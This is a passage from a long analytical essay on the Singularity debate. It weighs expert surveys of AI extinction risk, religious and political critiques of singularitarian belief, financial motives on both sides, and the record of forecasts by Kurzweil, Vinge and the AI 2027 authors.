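AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in late 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that over half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. In 2023, the median had reached 10 per cent on only one of the three versions of the question. Most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that AI companies invented the fear. But the answers were nearly two years old when they were published. Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent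 did not expect AI to solve one of the hardest open problems in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to such a problem in the same month that the survey results came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts. The median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but the experts disagree widely. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more, and another quarter said 30 per cent or less.

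One of the panel's results is also easy to misread. Experts estimated what share of the panel would choose each description of AI progress once 2030 was over. The average estimate was 23 per cent for "rapid" progress, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days, and 28 per cent for slow progress. The institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, which they are not, because someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid.

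Estimates of disaster also depend on definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" here included financial losses above 100 billion dollars, which a single severe hurricane can cause. These experts may therefore be no more worried about extinction than anybody else, even though their estimates sound more alarming than anything in the AI Impacts surveys.

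### Do the loudest speak for the rest?

Near-certainty of doom is rare even among people who work on AI risk professionally. In February 2026, a poll of 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field found a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is several times the figure for AI researchers in general, and about a quarter of Yudkowsky's. Opinion is just as divided within the *AI 2027* team. The estimates Pinker cites from Alexander never exceed one in three, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

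The most confident sceptics are no closer to their colleagues than the most confident believers are. This is easiest to see in odds, which treat confidence that something will happen the same way as confidence that it won't. The median researcher's 5 per cent in 2023 means odds of 1 to 19, while Yudkowsky's figure of at least 95 per cent means odds of at least 19 to 1, which are at least 361 times as high. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent means odds below 1 to 9,999, so the median researcher's odds are at least 526 times as high as his. Compared with the 10 per cent that over half of researchers chose in 2024, the gap is narrower for Yudkowsky and wider for LeCun.

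Critics are therefore right that Kurzweil is sure the Singularity will arrive and that Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of its result, but wrong to attribute such certainty to everyone who shares the concern. Bostrom, Alexander, Amodei and most of the researchers who answered the surveys think disaster is unlikely or merely possible, but too probable to ignore. That is enough to make many of them want action. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Most of them probably reached that view without being as certain as Yudkowsky.

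## Is the belief a faith or a sales pitch?

Some critics focus less on the Singularitarians' arguments than on the causes of their confidence. They say the belief is a religion expressed in technical language, or that it serves the people who build and sell AI. If these critics are right, how sure Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or Altman sounds should count for little, because all three would sound just as sure if the evidence were poor.

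### Floridi's two churches

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorts the people who argue about AI into two churches in his short 2015 paper *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. The Church of Singularitarians includes everyone who believes in "true AI", meaning machines like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Church of AItheists includes those who think true AI is impossible. Floridi uses "Singularitarian" as a critic's label. The believers he names are Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, none of whom came from the movement that coined the word.

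By his account, Singularitarians hold three dogmas:

1. Some form of superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its control.
3. One of the main duties of people alive today is to prevent the Singularity or make sure that it is benign.

Floridi thinks Singularitarianism has the elements of a religion: a struggle between good and evil, an approaching end, a demand to act before it is too late, and a hope of salvation. He calls the view irrefutable, like everything based on faith. He says believers favour dates for the singularity that are close enough to cause worry but too distant for them to be proved wrong in their lifetimes.

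Believers may argue that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but points out that humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. A conditional statement can be true even when its condition is very unlikely, so this one gives no reason to worry until someone shows that a superintelligence is likely to appear.

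Believers may also say that superintelligence *could* appear, but for Floridi this means only that the idea contains no contradiction. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being", which is merely logically possible. He adds that believers move from real problems, such as job losses, to imaginary ones without explaining how a self-parking car would acquire a mind.

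As a last resort, Singularitarians extrapolate from Moore's law. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 by 2014. If that trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential is often the start of an S-curve, as Modis also argued against Kurzweil.

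Floridi is almost as harsh on the AItheists. They argue that computers only shuffle symbols, that this can't amount to thought, and that there is therefore nothing to discuss. He thinks they have overreacted to Singularitarian nonsense. He complains that they keep changing what computers supposedly cannot do, and that they overlook how much ordinary software has already altered friendship, politics and war. His example is the philosopher John Searle, who had written a hostile review of Floridi's latest book.

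### Does Floridi meet his own standard?

Floridi's points about logic are correct, and they refute any case that rests only on an unsupported "if", a mere possibility or an extrapolated curve. But Good and Chalmers had offered more, and Floridi discusses neither of them. Chalmers's points about the brain and evolution are reasons to think human-level AI is more than a logical possibility. Floridi's comparison with the Four Horsemen works only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as they are, which is the question in dispute.

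Floridi himself concludes that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", so any worry about superintelligence is "laughable". His main reason is that nobody has any idea how to begin building it, partly because scientists understand so little about the brain. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it hardly justifies near-certainty, because developers today train very capable models without knowing in detail how they work. Floridi also agrees with Turing that the question "Can a machine think?" is too meaningless to deserve discussion. If so, his claim that true AI is implausible must be meaningless too, because it answers much the same question.

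The charge of irrefutability doesn't fit the best-known believers either. Vinge and Kurzweil both gave dates, so events can prove them wrong. Even the first of the three dogmas says only that superintelligence is *likely*. Evidence can raise or lower an estimate of that kind, which makes it an odd thing to call a dogma. (Floridi did offer a dated bet of his own, which is more than many people on either side have done.)

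A year later, Floridi (2016) sounded surer still, writing in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, "Luckily, Mr Musk is mistaken." He argued that computers are Turing machines, with no understanding, no consciousness and less intelligence than a mouse. This is close to the reasoning he had mocked in the AItheists. He added that existing technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. He was assuming that current methods cannot lead to full AI, and his main evidence was that chatbots still relied on tricks from the 1960s.

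*Should we be afraid of AI?* (Floridi, 2016) quotes Good's argument in full, but first responds with the story of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours. Tay's failure was a fair indication of the state of chatbots in 2016, but it has no bearing on any step of Good's argument. The essay also says that good philosophy is "almost always in the boring middle", yet its own phrase "utterly implausible" is as far from the middle as the views Floridi criticises.

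Floridi is more persuasive about existing machines. He argues that they do more and more tasks better than people, without understanding what they do, because people rebuild the world to suit the machines. Carmakers, for example, build whole factories around their robots. But this argument counts against his dismissal of superintelligence. If a machine can outperform people without understanding, it might also outperform them at AI research, which is all an intelligence explosion would require.

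### Can anyone prove that it is faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello tried to prove that belief in the Singularity is fideistic, meaning held as a matter of faith with little or no evidence, as Floridi later asserted. Their chapter, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", appeared in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The three compare the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection, because both are momentous, unseen and remote in time. They say that the likeness is structural and that they are not calling the Singularity supernatural.

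They hold that a belief in such an event is rational only if it rests on direct perception or on a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Any other belief in it is fideism. They judge the premises on a nine-step scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, where "probable" is one step above an even balance of evidence. They then take Chalmers's three-premise argument and allow a century for the events it predicts. The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether each premise is at least probable.

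They put most of their effort into the premise that people will build human-level AI, and work down the scale:

- It isn't certain, because one can deny it without contradiction. Perhaps human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can.
- It isn't beyond reasonable doubt, because some scholars hold that view of the mind and nobody has conclusively refuted them. (Selmer Bringsjord had defended it in a book, but few cognitive scientists share it.)
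- Nobody can see human-level AI approaching. In 2012, they wrote, a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer at conversation. No machine could turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a program, as beginners in programming classes do.
- It isn't even probable, since AI had so little to show for its fast hardware. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument" and add another. Believers never explain what the difference between human and superhuman intelligence consists of, so they cannot know that machines will probably cross it.

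The evidence from 2012 is out of date. Computers now hold conversations well beyond a toddler's ability, and AI writes most of Anthropic's code. If the belief was fideistic because machines could neither talk nor program, the same belief in the same words may be rational now. "Fideistic" therefore describes how well the evidence supported a belief at a given date, not a religious temperament.

The complaint that superhuman intelligence lacks a definition has also weakened. Replying in the same book, Vinge proposed a minimal case, a sped-up version of a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. The chapter had already argued that speed alone wouldn't be very impressive, using the example of aliens who play perfect chess by running a known method on faster hardware. But researchers can now measure some differences in ability directly, as TasteVal did for choosing experiments.

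Even if the proof succeeded, it would apply to fewer people than the paper's title suggests. Someone who gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance within a century, and wants governments to prepare, doesn't believe it will come and so can't be a fideist about it. Bringsjord and his co-authors also say that the Singularity may still happen.

### Salvation by software

Scholars of religion have looked for resemblances in the stories people tell about AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the popular-science books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. He finds nearly the same plot in both:

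| Ancient apocalypses | "Apocalyptic AI" |
| --- | --- |
| Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, and death destroys what they know |
| God will soon defeat evil | Technology will soon overcome the limits of the body |
| God will found a pure new kingdom | Minds will live in a virtual world |
| The saved will receive glorified, angelic bodies | People will copy their minds into machines |
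| The dead will rise | Powerful computers will recreate the dead as simulations |
| God has ordained all of this | The course of evolution makes all of this inevitable |

The books support his claim. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits such authors with being honest about it. He also looks at Japan, where Shinto finds the sacred in objects as well as living things. Shinto priests often performed rites when Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots. He quotes a Japanese engineer who says that people there regard a machine as "a friend or partner". Geraci infers that a society's religious background influences which robotic future it finds attractive.

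This explains the dream of leaving the body better than it explains the forecast of superintelligence. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, AI researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in about 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. A Jewish or Christian upbringing is evidently not what makes people think machine intelligence is near. Not all theologians recognise the dream of leaving the body as theirs, either. Geraci and Robinson recall that Noreen Herzfeld, who writes on religion and technology, found it at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are true.

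Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who also contributed to the collection by Eden and colleagues, asks what such believers get out of their belief. She criticizes Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler insofar as they promise immortality as software. Moravec thinks future machines will find enough clues in the solar system to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. Proudfoot replies that the clues would fit indefinitely many pasts, and that machines might care no more about us than we do about millipedes. She compares Bostrom's description of a bliss beyond human imagination with a passage in which the medieval philosopher Maimonides says the same of the world to come. She suggests that belief in the Singularity serves as therapy. According to terror management theory in psychology, people who know they will die calm themselves by believing in immortality and in powerful beings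 who provide it.

Proudfoot's case against digital resurrection is strong, but she bases her psychological explanation on similar wording in different books and didn't study any believers. If fear of death shaped their predictions, forecasters should place the Singularity just before they expect to die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in published AI forecasts in 2012 and found no sign of it, though both worked at institutes sympathetic to the idea of a Singularity. The theory fits Yudkowsky and Soares even less well, since people who want relief from the fear of death would be unlikely to choose the belief that everyone will soon die. Proudfoot accepts in a footnote that her explanation doesn't show the Singularity hypothesis is false.

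MIRI's view is also hard to place among the usual religious types. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a distinction between "millennialism", the expectation that a utopia will arrive peacefully, and "millenarianism", the expectation that it will arrive through catastrophe. Kurzweil is a millennialist by this definition. MIRI predicts a catastrophe with no utopia afterward and asks governments to prevent it.

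In her 2020 paper *Blessed by the Algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examined tweets in which ordinary users described good luck online, such as a post that spread widely, as a blessing from the algorithm. She argues that such talk implicitly treats AI as a god, and that it counts against the idea that technical progress makes societies less religious. Many of the tweets were probably jokes, and they concern existing software. They are evidence of how readily people use religious language about machines, but not of why anyone expects superintelligence.

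Religious language is still common in the debate, partly because critics use it too. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) announces that "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" and says so much excitement makes him suspicious. He also notes that definitions of AGI range from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of life, which is a better reason for suspicion than the excitement.

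Singularitarians anticipated the charge of mysticism, and Yudkowsky's *Principles* had already defined the Singularity as "non-mystical". That definition doesn't prove they weren't mystics, and the same document expressed hope for an Apotheosis. But it committed them to claims about causes, which outsiders can test, as economists are now doing by estimating the returns to AI research.

### An ideology with seven names

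Other critics trace the belief to politics. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, spells it out as transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the distant future.

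In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the moral outlook behind the goal has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the movement to build AGI has kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, and that its talk of benefiting humanity helps it escape accountability. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres adds that the people who want to speed up AI development and those who fear it share these origins.

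Much of the intellectual history is accurate, including the links from the Extropians to Yudkowsky and from him to the rationalists. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term "transhumanism", was also a leading eugenicist. But a shared history can't explain why some people in the bundle are building AGI while others, at MIRI, want governments to forbid it. The history of eugenics also has no bearing on whether returns to AI research diminish.

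Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on where these beliefs came from. Engineers can test a system that has a defined task, but nobody can properly test whether an all-purpose machine is safe, because nobody can say what it should do in every situation. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. MIRI's staff might well agree, even though Gebru and Torres treat their tradition as part of the problem.

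The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, extends the criticism to billionaires' plans for space and immortality in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks salvation through technology appeals to them because it turns every problem into one their companies can solve, justifies endless growth and promises an escape from all limits, including death. He also raises objections that don't depend on who proposes the plans, for instance that settlers on Mars would face radiation, poisonous soil and almost no air.

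In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba surveys the critical literature and blames singularitarian belief on a combination of science fiction, religious longing, corporate interest and libertarian politics. He reports that most scholars of existential risk are white men from rich Western countries, and that technology entrepreneurs have funded much of their work. This probably affects which dangers they study. Grba also suggests that one can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" in such writing without changing its meaning. That is true of some of Kurzweil's pages but not of the growth model, which depends on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, a quantity no one could estimate for a deity. Grba calls speculation about whether computers can reproduce human intelligence "utterly frivolous", but the question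 is worth asking because, as he says himself, nobody knows the answer.

### Who profits from the prophecy?

Floridi wrote that the last people you should ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is". He disclosed in the same paragraph that he sat on an advisory council for Google. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, applied this thought to the whole subject in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025, arguing that the prophecy is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his account, company heads warn of extinction to make themselves indispensable, race to build AGI to justify unlimited spending, and keep democratic oversight away by claiming a special responsibility. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect present harms, such as the algorithms that monitor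 warehouse workers.

O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and within days he was back and board members had resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that financial interests prevailed when they conflicted with the company's stated mission, but weaker evidence that nobody believed in the mission, since a board interested only in profit would have had little reason to dismiss Altman.

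O'Sullivan also observes that experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. He thinks the date stays near enough to attract investment but too far away for anyone to be held to account soon. If that were the whole explanation, the expected date should move back by about a year every year, but in the AI Impacts surveys it has recently moved much closer.

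O'Sullivan also weakens his argument from history by claiming that von Neumann told Ulam about machines that improve their own design. Ulam's account of the conversation mentions no such machines. But O'Sullivan is fairer than his thesis suggests. He grants that Yudkowsky's circle clarified questions of control, which later helped policymakers, and he objects mainly to what companies have done with the ideas.

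Alexander replied to this kind of argument in October 2026. He distinguishes three versions of the "corporate plot", in which companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He calls all three "clearly false", because researchers outside the companies are just as worried and the leaders were worried before they had companies.

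On the first point he cites the surveys of academics, and people who gave up money or position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him shares worth two million dollars. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth three billion dollars, says he isn't worried. If profiting from AI is a reason to dismiss someone's warnings, it is equally a reason to be wary of LeCun's reassurance.

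On the second point, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a discussion about AI risk between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. The worry is much older. As Eden and colleagues recall in their introduction, Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

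So the companies did not invent the fear, though they may still use it. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful were the most likely to found AI companies, so we should expect sincere believers to run them whether or not the belief is true. The charge about banning competitors also has some support. Grba notes that leading companies have argued that governments should license only developers with strong internal controls, which would favour the companies themselves.

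Alexander's own material contains evidence of both sincerity and commercial motives. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as an ethics adviser, and Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

### The money on the other side

Those who warn about AI make the same accusation against their opponents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a great deal of attention, and many posts attacked AI safety groups as a "doomer cult", a left-wing project or a front for big companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets with the help of AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine increased sharply just after Coxon resigned.

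Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group critical of AI companies, found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or its political allies. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds campaigns against AI regulation, and several groups that run such campaigns. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Johnston acknowledges that groups warning about AI are well funded, and that some frequent posters on the other side had no known link to the industry.

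Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake helped spread the backlash, but not how much of it they caused. He chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all criticism comes from the industry. The timing is ambiguous too, because sincere critics would also have posted more in a week when many people were discussing Coxon. If industry money doesn't refute the people who think AI is safe to build, the same is true of philanthropists' money and the people who think AI is dangerous.

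### What a motive can show

A scientific idea can resemble a religious one and still be right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists wrongly distrusted the idea because it resembled Genesis. In the 1960s, radio astronomers detected faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and this evidence persuaded most physicists.

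A speaker's motives affect how much a prediction should change a listener's mind. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 90 per cent chance of saying "superintelligence is near" if it is near and an 80 per cent chance if it is not, because saying so attracts investors either way. A listener who started at even odds should move only to 53 per cent. Suppose an academic with nothing to gain has a 60 per cent chance of saying it if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The same words should then move the listener to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but exposing a motive generally removes a reason to believe a prediction without providing a reason to reject it.

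Motives can explain why a belief spreads. The promise of eternal life helps explain the crowds at a film about Kurzweil, and donors' money helps explain the number of institutes that study extinction. Motives also suggest where to look for errors. A longing to escape death is most likely to distort claims about uploading minds, while commercial interest is most likely to distort a company's claims that its products are powerful, its rivals are reckless and it can be trusted to regulate itself. A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it, for example by resigning and forfeiting shares. A company's call for limits on its own models may also deserve more weight, unless the limits would hurt its competitors more.

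## Whose predictions have come true?

The Singularity has not happened by any of the predicted dates that have passed so far. However, sceptics have the worse record on what AI would be able to do, at least since about 2020, and forecasters with no side in the dispute were mostly too cautious as well. A fair comparison requires knowing exactly what each person predicted, for when, and who judged the result.

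### Sixty years of dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common, but predictors often said AI was 16 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

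Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. People learn to forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody had received such feedback about human-level AI. They added that managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. They thought a proof was probably not imminent because the conjecture was so old. None came for fourteen years, until a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude's help in November 2026.

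The paper's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, comes from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the database had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently took its label "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. The label marked predictions that relied on expert intuition without further reasons, so an expert who built a model counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

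Armstrong did find differences when he sorted the predictions by the predictor's field instead. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. Only 8 per cent of the AGI group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 per cent for the other researchers. This pattern would be expected if optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists that as one of two plausible sources of bias towards early dates. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers such forecasts fairly informative.

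The second bias may be large. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction, with no more weight than a single enthusiast's.

"About twenty years away" is a bad rule for predicting AGI, because people have applied it in every decade whatever the state of the technology. It could still turn out to be right for predictions made in 2012, when it meant 2028 to 2037, since many forecasters now expect AGI by then.

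### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge's window for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, is still open, with four years left. The early limit was a safe enough prediction. He named specific years in 1993 because a critic had complained that enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising AI within thirty years. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a conference talk, kept the same window.

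Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was aiming for a Singularity by about 2010. His institute guessed in its early literature that its own AI would overtake people at around that time if the institute had enough money. This was partly a plan, and plans can slip for reasons unrelated to the technology. As a forecast, it was wrong by more than 15 years.

Kurzweil has attached dates to so many predictions that people can calculate how often he is right. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he reviewed his predictions for 2009 and found 86 per cent of them entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong then recruited volunteers to grade the book's predictions for the same year, and they judged only a little over 40 per cent true or mostly true. Volunteers who later graded the predictions for 2019 accepted about a quarter and rejected about two-thirds.

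The two scores for 2009 don't cover exactly the same list, but they differ more in what they count as success. Kurzweil often predicted that most people would be using some technology, for example that most text would be dictated instead of typed. A generous grader can give credit because the technology exists and works, while a strict one can mark the prediction wrong because nearly everybody still types. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong introduces a later paper that examined Kurzweil's book alongside famous sceptical arguments by Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The paper concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement, and it applied this lesson to both camps.

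Kurzweil's most important prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, looks much better now than it did in 1999. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, but its rules require much longer interviews, so this test has not settled it. Kurzweil got most of the details of 2019 wrong, but he may turn out to be nearly right about the Turing test.

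### *AI 2027* and its predecessor

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" has probably aged best of all the believers' forecasts. Published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it described the coming years one at a time. Among other things, it predicted training runs costing over a hundred million dollars and American controls on exports of AI chips. Scott Alexander, by then Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". But the philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, agrees in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that it has held up surprisingly well.

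*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025, is harder to score because it is so detailed. A story with twenty independent details that are each 90 per cent likely has only a 12 per cent chance of getting all of them right. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, accepts that vague claims are safer but says specific ones teach people more, even when each is unlikely. It therefore makes more sense to compare the pace of events with the pace in the story.

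AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) finds that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario, so a year of predicted progress was taking about eighteen months. The scenario had the best AI solving 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

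AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August and now put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the clear miss on SWE-bench. The scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would trail by about six months. It wrongly predicted that China's government would by now have merged the country's leading AI projects, and it was further off about how many Americans would name AI as a major national concern.

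*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, reports that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, late by weeks rather than months. The scenario had been published only in April, so a month's delay on a four-month forecast means events took about a quarter longer than predicted. The same proportional error would make a ten-year forecast two and a half years late.

### The model behind the dates

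The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a mathematical model, which the blogger titotal criticised in June 2025. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many fit into sixty months. titotal objected that there was little evidence for that curve, and that once a modeller assumes it, the starting point hardly matters. For example, ten doublings take 39 months under this assumption and twenty take 53, so an AI that starts a thousand times further from the goal reaches it only 14 months later. At a steady six months per doubling, it would reach the goal five years later.

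titotal also complained that a curve the team had publicised did not match its own model. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged an error in a graph it shared, and the error affects the score. On one measure of coding ability, real progress matches a corrected central path almost exactly, at 1.04 times its pace, but runs at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the faulty graph. In August 2026 the project added two other methods, which extrapolate from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. One reason was that people disagreed about how sharply the curve of task lengths should bend, and the choice could produce vastly different dates. Its forecasts now combine all three methods.

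The model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland never fully trusted it and moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. titotal's critique is a good reason to give the model's precise output little weight, though AI could still arrive early for other reasons.

The authors' dates first moved later and then came back:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
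| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| February 2026 | AI does all coding | Median of 2029 for Kokotajlo, early 2030s for Lifland |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
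| November 2026 | The same | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

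Forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence, and these did so publicly and in both directions. But how badly the evidence surprised them should worry their readers. In August, three ways of extrapolating had given nearly the same date, which made the team somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, it had to explain a speed-up that even its most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 per cent. If METR's guess about the cause is correct, the people most often accused of exaggerating had underestimated the pace.

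### What the sceptics ruled out

In 2015, Luciano Floridi tested his scepticism with a bet. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, had said on 16 July 2013 that many people in AI thought a computer would pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if any program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018. He invited Schmidt, Gates, Hawking and Musk to bet against him with a food of their own choosing.

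No program won the gold medal by that date, or ever, so Floridi was right. His bet had a date, a judge and a forfeit, and few predictions on either side have all three. But it tested Schmidt's five-year forecast, not the view Floridi was attacking. Kurzweil's date was 2029, and Vinge's range ran to 2030. Floridi's larger claim, that true AI is "utterly implausible", had no deadline. Ten years after he made that claim, a chatbot could pass for a person in a short conversation.

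Theodore Modis's forecast is just as easy to check. He fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off near 72 per cent of the population. In the United States more than nine adults in ten are now online, and even the worldwide share has passed 72 per cent. Modis was right that growth would slow, since the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but he set the ceiling too low. Estimating the ceiling is also the weak point of his case against the Singularity.

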